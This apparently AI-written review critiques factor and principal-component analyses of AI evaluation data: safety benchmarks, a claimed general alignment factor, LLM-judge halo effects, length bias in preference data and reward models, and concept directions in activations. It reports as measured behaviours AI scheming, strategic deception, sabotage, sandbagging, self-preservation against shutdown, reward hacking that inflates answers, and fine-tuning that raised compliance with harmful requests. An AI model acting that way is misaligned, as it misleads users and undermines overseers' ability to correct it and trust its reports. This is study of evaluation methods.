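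These differences make sense if "safety" covers several unrelated behaviours. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the *Safetywashing* data for nine benchmarks that are not closely tied to capability. Many of them barely correlated with each other, though the three jailbreak tests did correlate. Desai and colleagues found that refusing harmful requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals were negatively correlated (−0.42). They also found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an LLM judge than if both were meant to measure the same concept. A first component of many safety scores could therefore partly reflect how researchers graded the answers.

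Changes in training can also alter what a benchmark measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they counted refusals as wrong answers. Low WMDP accuracy used to suggest that a model lacked dangerous knowledge, but a capable model can now score low by refusing to answer. Refusals could therefore weaken the correlation between WMDP accuracy and capability even if newer models know more about weapons than older ones.

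## Is there a general factor of alignment?

The safety benchmarks in the previous section often disagreed about which models were safest. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, by contrast, Nora Petrova and John Burden scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that models that scored well on one usually scored well on the others. They concluded that alignment is a unified construct comparable to g in human intelligence.

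### One component from 37 behaviours

The benchmark has 904 scenarios, many of which put a model under growing pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a business that spends $150 to acquire each customer, who then pays $60. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money for years, and later mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. A good response maintains the criticism. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores each conversation from 1 to 5 using a list of desired behaviours and failures for that scenario. A higher score always means better conduct, so a high score for "deception" means the model did not deceive.

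Petrova and Burden standardised the scores and ran PCA. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. PC1 explained 60.2% of the variance and PC2 only 7.8%. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, far above the parallel analysis threshold of 5.34, and 36 of the 37 behaviours had positive loadings.

| Category | Mean loading on PC1 | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
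| Non-manipulation | 0.91 | Strategic deception, 0.96 | Commercial optimisation, 0.80 |
| Scheming | 0.79 | Long-horizon sabotage, 0.93 | Self-preferential bias, 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.77 | Privacy, 0.93 | Tool-use safety, 0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.69 | Deception, 0.96 | Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 0.23 |
| Robustness | 0.57 | General robustness, 0.80 | Instruction hierarchy, 0.43 |
| Corrigibility | 0.55 | Goal stability, 0.89 | Self-preservation, −0.11 |

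Petrova and Burden suggest that if the factor is real, evaluators could test fewer behaviours, training on one behaviour might improve others, and a general score might predict behaviour nobody has tested. But they say that 24 models are too few for firm conclusions, and that the correlations might arise because developers apply similar training to many behaviours.

The loadings suggest a narrower name than "alignment". PC1 correlates most strongly with not deceiving or manipulating users. Its loading on accepting valid corrections, which the benchmark calls corrigibility, is only 0.47, so it accounts for 22% of the variance there. This is partly because almost every model does well on corrigibility, with an average score of 4.60 out of 5. The benchmark also includes overlapping behaviours, such as "privacy" and "privacy protection", which pull PC1 towards whatever they share.

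Petrova and Burden read the negative loading of self-preservation as a possible tension between accepting shutdown and pursuing goals persistently. But with 24 models, a correlation has to reach about ±0.40 to differ significantly from zero, and this one is −0.113. They also seem to reverse the scale when they write that models high on the general factor show less self-preserving behaviour. A high self-preservation score means that a model accepts human control, so the negative loading would imply that models high on the general factor accept it slightly less.

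*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a factor analysis of refusal alone, using models' responses to harmful prompts in several languages. It found a dominant factor, with an eigenvalue ratio of 7.37, and the paper concludes that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. But correlations across models cannot show the mechanism inside any one of them. A dominant factor is also less surprising here, because every item measures refusal.

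### Four indicators and nine developers

Petrova and Burden answer the worry about sample size by pointing to four indicators that agree: the share of variance, the parallel analysis, the mostly positive correlations and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha is a standard measure of how consistently the items in a test vary together. For K standardised items with an average correlation of r̄, it is

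α = K r̄ / (1 + (K − 1) r̄)

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, Cronbach's alpha is 0.978 and PC1 must explain at least 55% of the variance. Both figures therefore depend mostly on the average correlation and add little information beyond it. Alpha is also high for almost any long list of items, and would be 0.90 here even if the average correlation were only 0.2.

Parallel analysis shows that chance could not easily produce a component this large in such a small table. But it could easily miss a second factor, since the second eigenvalue is only about 2.9.

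The 24 models are also not independent, because they come from only nine developers. Anthropic's three models ranked first, second and fourth, and Mistral's three ranked last. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the published overall scores, whereas differences between nine arbitrary groups would account for about 35% on average. The effective sample size is therefore closer to nine than to 24.

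A developer that invests heavily in post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, probably works on honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation together. The scores would then be correlated even if none of these behaviours affected another, as in the example of two generations of models. Subtracting each developer's average before the PCA would test this, but three of the nine developers have only one model in the sample, so a convincing test would need many more models.

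### How a judge can create a factor

One judge scored every conversation. To validate it, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score, but the judge and the raters hardly agreed on which failures had occurred (F1 was 0.11, compared with 0.69 for desired behaviours). Petrova and Burden suggest that the criteria may be ambiguous or the annotation interface inadequate. A judge that scores conversations accurately overall but identifies specific behaviours poorly would make different behaviours look more alike than they are.

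A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the 37 behaviours are unrelated and each has variance one across models. The judge likes the writing style of some models, however, and adds c × s to all of a model's scores, where s measures the model's style and also has variance one. Any two behaviours then correlate at

r = c² / (1 + c²)

If c is 0.5, the correlation is 0.2 and the first eigenvalue is 1 + 36(0.2) = 8.2. This is above the threshold of 5.34, so a taste for style could by itself produce a factor that passes parallel analysis. To produce the observed average correlation of 0.54, c would have to be about 1.08, so style would affect the scores slightly more than behaviour does. That seems unlikely given how well the judge's scores matched people's. Style could well inflate the factor, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

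Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 conversations. The new scores correlated at 0.77 and 0.72 respectively with those of Claude Opus 4.5, and all three judges rated Claude models higher than the others by similar margins. This is good evidence that Opus 4.5 was not biased towards Claude models because they were its own family, but all three judges could still be biased towards the same style. This is a practical concern because Desai and colleagues found that sharing an LLM judge made benchmarks agree more than sharing a concept did.

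A stronger check would use different judges for different behaviours and see whether the correlations persist. This is a simple case of the multitrait-multimethod design, which *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes as measuring several traits by several methods to separate variance due to the trait from variance due to the method.

The risk is greater when a judge gives several scores in one call, because one impression can affect them all, which psychologists call the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had six LLM judges score student essays. When they scored each aspect of an essay in a separate call, the median correlation between aspects, after adjusting for the essay's overall level, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements in its main runs for this reason. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that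 the halo effect was stronger in LLMs than in trained human raters. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, each conversation tests one behaviour, so an impression could affect several scores only if something like style carried it from one conversation to the next.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) covers 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini to prompts that invite flattery or agreement. A Gemini judge scored each response for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance in a single call, and the three scores correlated with one another at 0.32 to 0.40. PC1 of these scores would explain about 57% of the variance, and a researcher could easily name it "misalignment".

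Keough first describes the correlations as failures that cluster together, but later warns that halo effects could also produce them. The judge did not check facts against an outside source. It gave 94% of the responses the best possible truthfulness score, so the other 6% drive the correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness.

In this audit, whether sycophancy and compliance look like one property or two can depend on the rater. Five people scored 73 of the responses, and their scores for the two traits correlated at 0.71, while the LLM judge's scores for the same responses correlated at 0.07. The human panel was not independent, as it consisted of Keough, three family members and one other person. Three other LLM judges, working on a larger sample, gave correlations between 0.23 and 0.41.

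### Response styles in questionnaires

A model's own habits of responding can create a factor too. Personality questionnaires make this easy to detect, because many contain items worded in opposite directions. For example, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism. People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, so their average responses to the two kinds of item are negatively correlated. A respondent who favours one end of the scale whatever the question will score high on both kinds or low on both. If each response is the sum of a trait, a bias towards one end of the scale and noise, the covariance between the two averages is

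variance of the bias − variance of the trait

and its sign shows which of them is larger.

For *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlations between items worded toward a trait and items worded against it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from 0.61 to 0.81 for models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. They then added a set of risk-taking questionnaires and tasks. Where all or nearly all the items pointed in the same direction, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 for the models, which would normally count as excellent. Where the two directions were balanced,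 the average correlation between items was close to zero.

The direction of this bias varies between studies. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that early models tended to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that five models leaned towards answering "no" to English questions, in most cases even when "no" meant agreement. Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions, including smaller ones in the leading commercial models.

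*Pressure Reveals Character* has the same design problem, although it uses judges' scores of behaviour rather than questionnaire answers. On most of its behaviours, a model scores well by resisting something, such as a harmful request, a manipulative user or a false claim. Two of the exceptions, accepting corrections and accepting shutdown, have two of the weaker loadings on PC1 (0.47 and −0.11). This could mean that PC1 partly reflects a general readiness to push back, although high average scores and chance could also explain it. More scenarios in which the right response is to agree, help or defer would separate that readiness from alignment.

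### Is the factor just capability?

To test whether the factor only reflects capability, Petrova and Burden correlated the models' PC1 scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index and found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. They conclude that capability leaves nearly half of the variance in PC1 scores unexplained, since it explains 52% (0.72 squared). With so few models, however, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so capability might explain anywhere from 16% to 78% of the variance.

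The unexplained part could also be measurement error, which weakens correlations. The attenuation formula gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is not random error. Suppose two tests measure the same property, so that their true correlation is 1, and their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.65. Random error then lowers the observed correlation to √(0.80 × 0.65) = 0.72. The same effect appears in Sunkavalli's essay data, where the best LLM judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with a trained human rater, but even a second trained rater correlated with the first at only 0.62 to 0.77.

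Petrova and Burden report an alpha of 0.978 for their alignment scores. With scores that reliable, a true correlation of 1 would imply that the Epoch index has a reliability of only about 0.53 (0.72² / 0.978), which is implausibly low for an index that combines many benchmarks. Random error alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the observed correlation is 0.72 rather than 1, unless the correlation in this small sample happens to be well below its true value.

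But anything the behaviours share raises alpha, including a judge's taste in style and the effects of each developer's training, so the unexplained half may be consistent without being alignment. Other measures with the same name don't clearly support reading it as alignment either. In the MASK benchmark, honesty fell as training compute rose, whereas here "honesty" has a loading of 0.87 on a component that rises with capability.

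### Raising one trait at a time

Comparing released models cannot show whether improving one behaviour improves the others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by raising one of 24 traits at a time in three models and measuring the other 23. The traits included honesty, cooperation, power-seeking and sycophancy. They used four methods to raise a trait: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward.

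The typical side effect on another trait was about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait. To look for clusters, Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, using 73 to 89 modified versions of each model. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance and were very similar across the three models:

- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy rose and fell together.
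- Agreeableness and care for the user went together, and against punitiveness.
- Honesty and humility went with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

This count is not strong evidence against a general factor, because Hunter and colleagues used varimax rotation, which can hide one. They had also subtracted each method's average side effects, which removes any change common to all of that method's runs. When analyzed alone, the fine-tuning runs supported only one or two factors.

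The individual side effects are better evidence. Fine-tuning for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.84 on a standardised scale), more punitive (by 0.62) and less caring towards the user. If each intervention worked by moving a single alignment factor, raising one good trait should have improved the others. Training for honesty and humility also lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. PCA cannot represent this asymmetry, because the correlation between two traits is the same in both directions.

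Side effects also depended on the training method. Fine-tuning had similar side effects across models (a rank correlation of 0.71), but these were less similar to the side effects of reinforcement learning (0.42), even when both methods targeted the same trait.

Hunter and colleagues found one broad change common to the fine-tuning runs, which they call drift. The average side effect of the other runs predicted a new run's results with a rank correlation of 0.58, without any information about which trait the new run targeted. Even neutral training data produced a weaker version of drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. It closely matched the difference between this model and its base version (0.88), which suggests that almost any further training undoes some of the post-training.

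Drift can also produce a positive manifold inside a model. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of a base model on different traits and recorded how each copy's average activations changed. All 276 pairs of changes had positive cosine similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because of a shift that appeared whatever the trait. After they removed this shift, traits that should be opposites were no more opposed than random pairs. Without centring, the first principal component of these changes would probably have been the shared shift, and "alignment" would have been a poor label for it.

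In these experiments, Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and the example answers may have contained hints of several traits. A single LLM judge again gave all the scores, although a second judge agreed closely on a sample of 1,200 responses (0.92).

Drift offers a plausible real cause for part of Petrova and Burden's factor. If released models differ in how thoroughly they were post-trained, many behaviours will improve or worsen together. But the results for cooperation show that a developer cannot count on training one good behaviour to improve the rest, even if the best-behaved released models do well on nearly all of them.

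## Does the main axis of preference data reflect quality or length?

An LLM judge that favours a certain style can inflate a factor in alignment scores, and human judgements carry a similar risk. Developers train many language models on preference data. These data record which of two responses to a prompt someone chose, but usually not why. People may choose a long answer because it is more accurate, covers more, or looks thorough.

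Reward models, which learn to predict these choices, usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. In a neural reward model, the score is typically a weighted sum, r = w′φ. Here φ is the response's embedding (the activations in the network's last layer), and the weights w are called the reward head. Only differences between scores matter, so each pair can be reduced to one vector, z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). Researchers run PCA on a table with one of these vectors per row. The columns can also be simpler features, such as word count.

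### Variance is not importance

Suppose the table has only two columns, length and accuracy, and the differences between chosen and rejected responses are independent and normally distributed.

| Feature | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Mean square | Choices it predicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6 | 3 | 9.36 | 58% |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 1 | 1.64 | 79% |

Without centring, PCA maximises the mean square (the variance plus the squared mean). PC1 is almost purely length, with a weight of 0.998 against 0.06 for accuracy, and it accounts for 85% of the total mean square. Yet the chosen response is longer in only 58% of pairs and more accurate in 79%. The best weighted combination of the two features predicts 79.5% of choices, less than a percentage point more than accuracy alone. How well a feature predicts choices depends on its mean difference relative to its standard deviation,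 which is 0.2 for length and 0.8 for accuracy.

Preprocessing can change the answer. Centring raises length's share to 90%. Dividing each column by its standard deviation without centring makes PC1 mostly accuracy, with 63% of the total. Doing both leaves two uncorrelated columns of equal variance, so there is no main axis.

A more basic problem is that the result of uncentred PCA doesn't depend on people's choices. Reversing a choice turns z into −z, which leaves the products of pairs of entries in z unchanged, and PCA uses only those products. The components would be the same if every choice had been random. Centred PCA does depend on the choices, but only because it subtracts the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is the simplest evidence of what people prefer.

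*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which one people choose. PCA on preference data finds measurable preferences, which depend heavily on how researchers produced the responses. The responses in the PRISM dataset come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content.

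### Turning components into reward models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use each component as a reward head in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They ran PCA on the embedding differences for 550,000 preference pairs, then scored new responses along each component. They included both directions of each component because its sign is arbitrary. They call the result a decomposed reward model.

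Their mathematical argument for this method doesn't work. It starts from the Bradley–Terry objective with centred data and a penalty of strength p on large weights, and approximates 1 − σ(x) as ½ + kx for small x. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Cw = (2p/k)w

where C is the covariance matrix. This looks like the equation for principal components, and Luo and colleagues describe the connection as approximate. But k is −¼, which would make the eigenvalue negative, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The only solution is w = 0. After centring, chosen and rejected responses no longer differ on average, so the best linear reward gives every response the same score. Any case for the method has to come from experiments.

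Of the 100 heads Luo and colleagues examined, the first had the best overall accuracy, and they call it the most informative. With a reward model based on Gemma 2B, it scored 73.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 73.3% for a single head trained in the usual way. A later survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), makes the stronger claim that the first head is aligned with the majority preference. A more modest explanation is that the embeddings came from a network already trained as a reward model, so they probably vary a lot along the direction it uses for scoring. PC1 may largely recover that network's existing score, including any bias towards length.

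The other heads got their labels from the test categories on which they did best. Head 9 was the best for humour (96.4%) and joint best for user-friendliness (79.8%), while head 12 was the best for storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luck cannot explain these results, because if 100 heads guessed at random on 80 examples, the best would typically reach about 64%. But a head that does well on both humour and user-friendliness might track an informal tone or short sentences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what each head captures, and they don't report how the heads' scores relate to length.

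They also tested whether the heads help a reward model adapt to new users. Five categories from a dataset called RPR, such as humour and scientific rigour, stood in for the users. For each category, they used five examples to give more weight to the heads that fitted best, then tested the weighted combination.

| Source of embeddings | One trained head, no adaptation | Random heads, adapted | PCA heads, adapted |
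|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The PCA heads performed best each time. With the smallest model, though, randomly drawn heads achieved 72% of the same gain, so most of the benefit there came from having many directions to choose among. PCA made much more difference with the instruction-tuned model, where random heads did worse than no adaptation. (The paper reports a 26% improvement over the trained head in that case, but this figure matches the improvement over random heads, and the improvement over the trained head is about 7%.) These gains in prediction don't depend on whether the heads are labelled correctly.

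Movva and colleagues tested more directly whether components can be named. In each of seven datasets, they took the top 32 principal components of the embedding differences and asked a language model to describe each one from five pairs with high scores. A second model then applied the description to 300 other pairs. On average, only 4.9 of the 32 descriptions agreed with the component's scores significantly better than chance. The average was 12.7 for the 32 single embedding coordinates with the highest variance, and 19.6 for a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each pair with only a few active features. Those features are meant to be simple enough to describe, whereas a principal component can mix many unrelated differences.

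### A shared direction that is hard to name

If most people want similar things, a single direction might still predict their choices well. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fitted a reward with one direction shared by everyone and a separate adjustment for each person. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy on the Community Alignment dataset by less than 0.1 percentage points. The method found individual differences that the researchers had planted in the data, though it might miss weaker ones. Movva and colleagues, however, found a small benefit from personalisation in the same dataset. They estimated that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend, and adjusting for this one preference improved a standard measure of prediction by up to 1.1%.

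The shared direction is not length, since word count predicts only 50.8% of choices in Community Alignment, but it has no obvious interpretation either. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for 11 concepts, and seven aligned with it more than random directions would. The closest, "confidence", had a cosine similarity of 0.077, so it accounts for about 0.6% of the shared direction's squared norm. The concept directions were also unreliable. When two language models wrote example texts for "repetition" from the same prompts, the resulting directions should have been nearly identical, but their cosine similarity was −0.25.

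The researchers fitted the shared direction separately on two halves of the annotators. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for the same pairs correlated at 0.92. This can happen when the vectors differ mainly along dimensions where the responses hardly vary. Comparing scores is therefore a better test of whether two directions measure the same thing than comparing angles.

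Eldagla and colleagues also found a dominant direction unrelated to preference. The published code for an earlier personalisation method stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, so the rejected responses appeared with brackets and quotation marks. Every direction the method learned converged on this formatting difference. Accuracy was about 98%, even on held-out data, because the held-out pairs had the same flaw. It fell to about 59% after the formatting was corrected.

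A large shared component can still contain real quality. In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, LLM judges' scores for different traits had raw correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. Sunkavalli attributes these correlations mainly to the essays themselves, since writers who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and doesn't count them as evidence of a halo effect.

### How strong is the preference for length?

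Early evidence that length matters came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared outputs before and after this training on three datasets. It grouped the outputs by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band.

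| Dataset | Reward gain left at similar lengths | Pairs in which people's choice was longer | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions answered from the web) | 2% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 53% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 27% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The preference labels were synthetic in RLCD and came from upvotes in Stack. The data favored longer responses modestly, about as strongly as in the example with length and accuracy. Yet the reward models' scores tracked length closely, and on WebGPT almost all the improvement in reward came from longer responses.

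Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training. The judges' bias toward length doesn't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight outputs from the original model produced even longer answers but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length must have changed something else, perhaps by encouraging more descriptive answers.

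More recent results vary with the data and the reward model. *PIKA* (2025) analysed 5,000 prompts with five responses each and found that the response the reward model preferred was only 7.5% longer than the rejected one. The model chose the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between reward and length was 0.31. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on short and long versions of correct answers to maths questions. An older model rewarded verbosity, but some state-of-the-art models penalised it, which suggests that developers had overcorrected.

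Judges and reward models can also prefer different responses than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then rewrote each exaggerated version back, so that both responses in a pair were rewrites. Preference models chose the more verbose version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with preference was 0.36 for a reward model but −0.12 for people. The exception was list formatting, which people favored nearly as much as the reward models did.

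### Style control

Many evaluators now correct for length statistically. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, needed such a correction. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate against its own standard answers of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to model the log-odds of winning as the sum of three terms, which represent the difference between the models, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rates, which narrows the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

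The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters like long answers too, so the better agreement suggests that the LLM judge had favored length more than they did. It can't show whether the degree to which voters favored length was justified.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.ai, applies a similar correction to its own votes. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method, describes it as a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term:

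P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ′z)

Here r is each model's rating, and z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in number of headings, list items and bold passages. The weights γ show how much each feature helps an answer win. Since every model has its own rating, γ depends on how votes between the same two models change when their answers differ more or less in style. Arena.ai has shown the adjusted ratings by default since May 2025.

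Formatting needs its own terms because controlling for length does not remove its effect. Movva and colleagues found that, at equal length, Markdown formatting such as headings and lists raised an answer's win rate in Arena data by 19 percentage points.

### Is length part of quality?

The case against removing length is that some readers want detail. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) treats verbosity as a preference on which users legitimately differ, and Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that models that use heavy formatting, such as gpt-oss-120b, fell in a French chatbot arena's ranking after style adjustment. The paper cautions that their original ranks weren't necessarily inflated, because the adjustment may also remove credit for complete answers. Adjusting safety scores for capability raises the same difficulty.

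However, a more detailed answer has more chances to be wrong, and judges don't necessarily notice the errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a model trained to satisfy lists of criteria, many of which required an answer to include a particular point. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and longer answers met more of these criteria but also made more claims that could be wrong. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges comparing answers about images were over 65% accurate on the original data, where the more informative answer was usually correct. Their accuracy fell to slightly above chance on data balanced so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time.

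A small example shows why different corrections can disagree. Suppose an answer's extra length consists of useful detail and padding, which vary independently and with equal variance, and a reader cares only about the detail. Regressing the reader's satisfaction on length then gives a slope of 0.5, because half of the variance in length comes from useful detail.

Regression adjustment subtracts 0.5 for every extra unit of length. An answer with one more unit of detail gets half the credit it should, and one with an extra unit of padding loses half a point, although this reader doesn't mind padding. The method estimates which answer would win if both had the same length, assuming that the regression has the right form and that nothing else changes with length. A developer could also game the method by cutting short the answers its model was worst at, because the regression would attribute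 the losses to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of the length term to prevent this.

Comparing answers of similar length avoids assuming a formula for the effect of length. When two answers are equally long, the one with more detail has less padding, so matching identifies a preference for density. It can't show whether a longer answer would have been better. Pairs of similar length may also be scarce. RLHF raised the average WebGPT answer from 100 to 230 tokens, leaving little overlap between old and new outputs, so Singhal and colleagues also analysed a more restrained version of the training. In that version, 15% of the reward gain remained when they compared outputs of similar length, compared with 2% after standard training.

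In a controlled rewrite, researchers change the length of one answer and measure how the judge responds. In the example, adding padding has no effect on the reader and adding detail has its full effect. A rewrite therefore identifies the effect of whatever it changed, which may not be length alone. One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustrative verbose rewrites turns a sentence on the benefits of exercise into one that also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A judge that prefers it may be responding to the new information. Formatting is easier to test this way, and *What Wins a Vote?* recommends that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers.

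Correcting for length can improve reward models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which removing the part of the reward that length predicts raised average RewardBench scores by 3.11 points across 33 reward models. But removing one bias can leave or worsen others. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this is a general risk when a reward model relies on several correlated features, because a model trained against the corrected reward can exploit the features that remain.

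## When does the first component of a model's activations match the concept under study?

PCA on a model's activations has the same weakness as PCA on preference data. The largest difference between texts is often not the one a researcher wants to study. A researcher looking for an "honesty" direction may instead find one that separates long texts from short ones. Simple calculations show when this happens and why other methods can succeed on the same data.

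### Four ways to extract a direction

A researcher who wants a direction for a concept usually collects texts that show it and texts that don't, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. There are four common ways to turn these activations into a direction:

- Pooled PCA puts both classes of text in one table, subtracts the overall mean and takes PC1. It needs no labels.
- PCA on pair differences starts from contrast pairs, meaning two inputs that are meant to differ only in the concept. It subtracts one activation from the other within each pair and takes PC1 of the results. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced this method as "linear artificial tomography", or LAT.
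- Difference in means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other.
- A linear classifier, or probe, learns the weights that best predict the label, and the researcher uses those weights as the direction.

These methods can disagree even in a very simple case. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, A and B. Texts with the concept are higher by 2 on A and no different on B. Within each class both coordinates are normally distributed with variance one, and they correlate at 0.9 because both respond to the topic of the text. With plenty of data and equal classes, three of the methods give these results:

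| Method | Direction (A, B) | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 84% |
| Pooled PCA | (0.86, 0.51) | 74% |
| Linear classifier | (0.74, −0.67) | 99% |

PC1 tilts towards the variation that A and B share. The classifier tilts away from it, because subtracting B removes much of the topic noise from A. Of the three, only difference in means points directly from one class to the other. PCA on pair differences would too if both texts in each pair had the same topic and the software handled the mean correctly.

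### When pooled PCA finds the concept

Let p be the share of texts with the concept, δ the difference between the two class means, and s² the variance within each class along the direction of δ. The class means lie at distances (1 − p)|δ| and p|δ| from the overall mean. Weighting the squares of these distances by the sizes of the classes gives p(1 − p)|δ|², so the total variance along the concept axis is

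s² + p(1 − p)|δ|²

If this axis is uncorrelated with the other variation in the data, PC1 matches the concept when this sum is larger than the variance along every other direction.

If s² = 1, |δ| = 4 and the classes are equal in size, the variance along the concept axis is 1 + 16/4 = 5. PC1 is then the concept axis if the largest nuisance (variation unrelated to the concept) has a variance of 4, but the nuisance axis if it has a variance of 9. In both cases, a cut-off halfway between the classes on the concept axis would classify 97.7% of texts correctly. Failure to find a concept in PC1 is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

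Class balance also matters. If only 10% of the texts had the concept, the variance along its axis would fall to 2.44, and even the smaller nuisance would come first. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, cuts both classes to the same size before PCA, which maximizes p(1 − p).

Some researchers run PCA only on texts that have the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this when comparing methods on 500 concepts. With p = 1 the second term is zero, so PC1 can reflect only differences among the positive examples. However, including the negative examples did not significantly improve the results, which suggests that other variation was larger than the variation due to the concept even then. Each row in the data was a single token, so much of that other variation may have come from the words themselves.

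### What else can dominate raw activations

In many transformer models, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest, sometimes only at particular tokens such as the first one. Researchers call these "massive activations" or "rogue dimensions", and they can easily dominate PC1. If one coordinate is higher by 100 in just 1% of the rows, the formula above gives it a variance contribution of 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. PC1 then separates that 1% of rows from the others, regardless of the concept under study.

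Token position, word frequency and text length can also dominate the first component if they vary widely in the sample. Taking every activation from the same kind of token removes some of this variation, and plotting PC1 scores against length and position will often reveal the rest. Standardising the coordinates limits the effect of a few very large ones.

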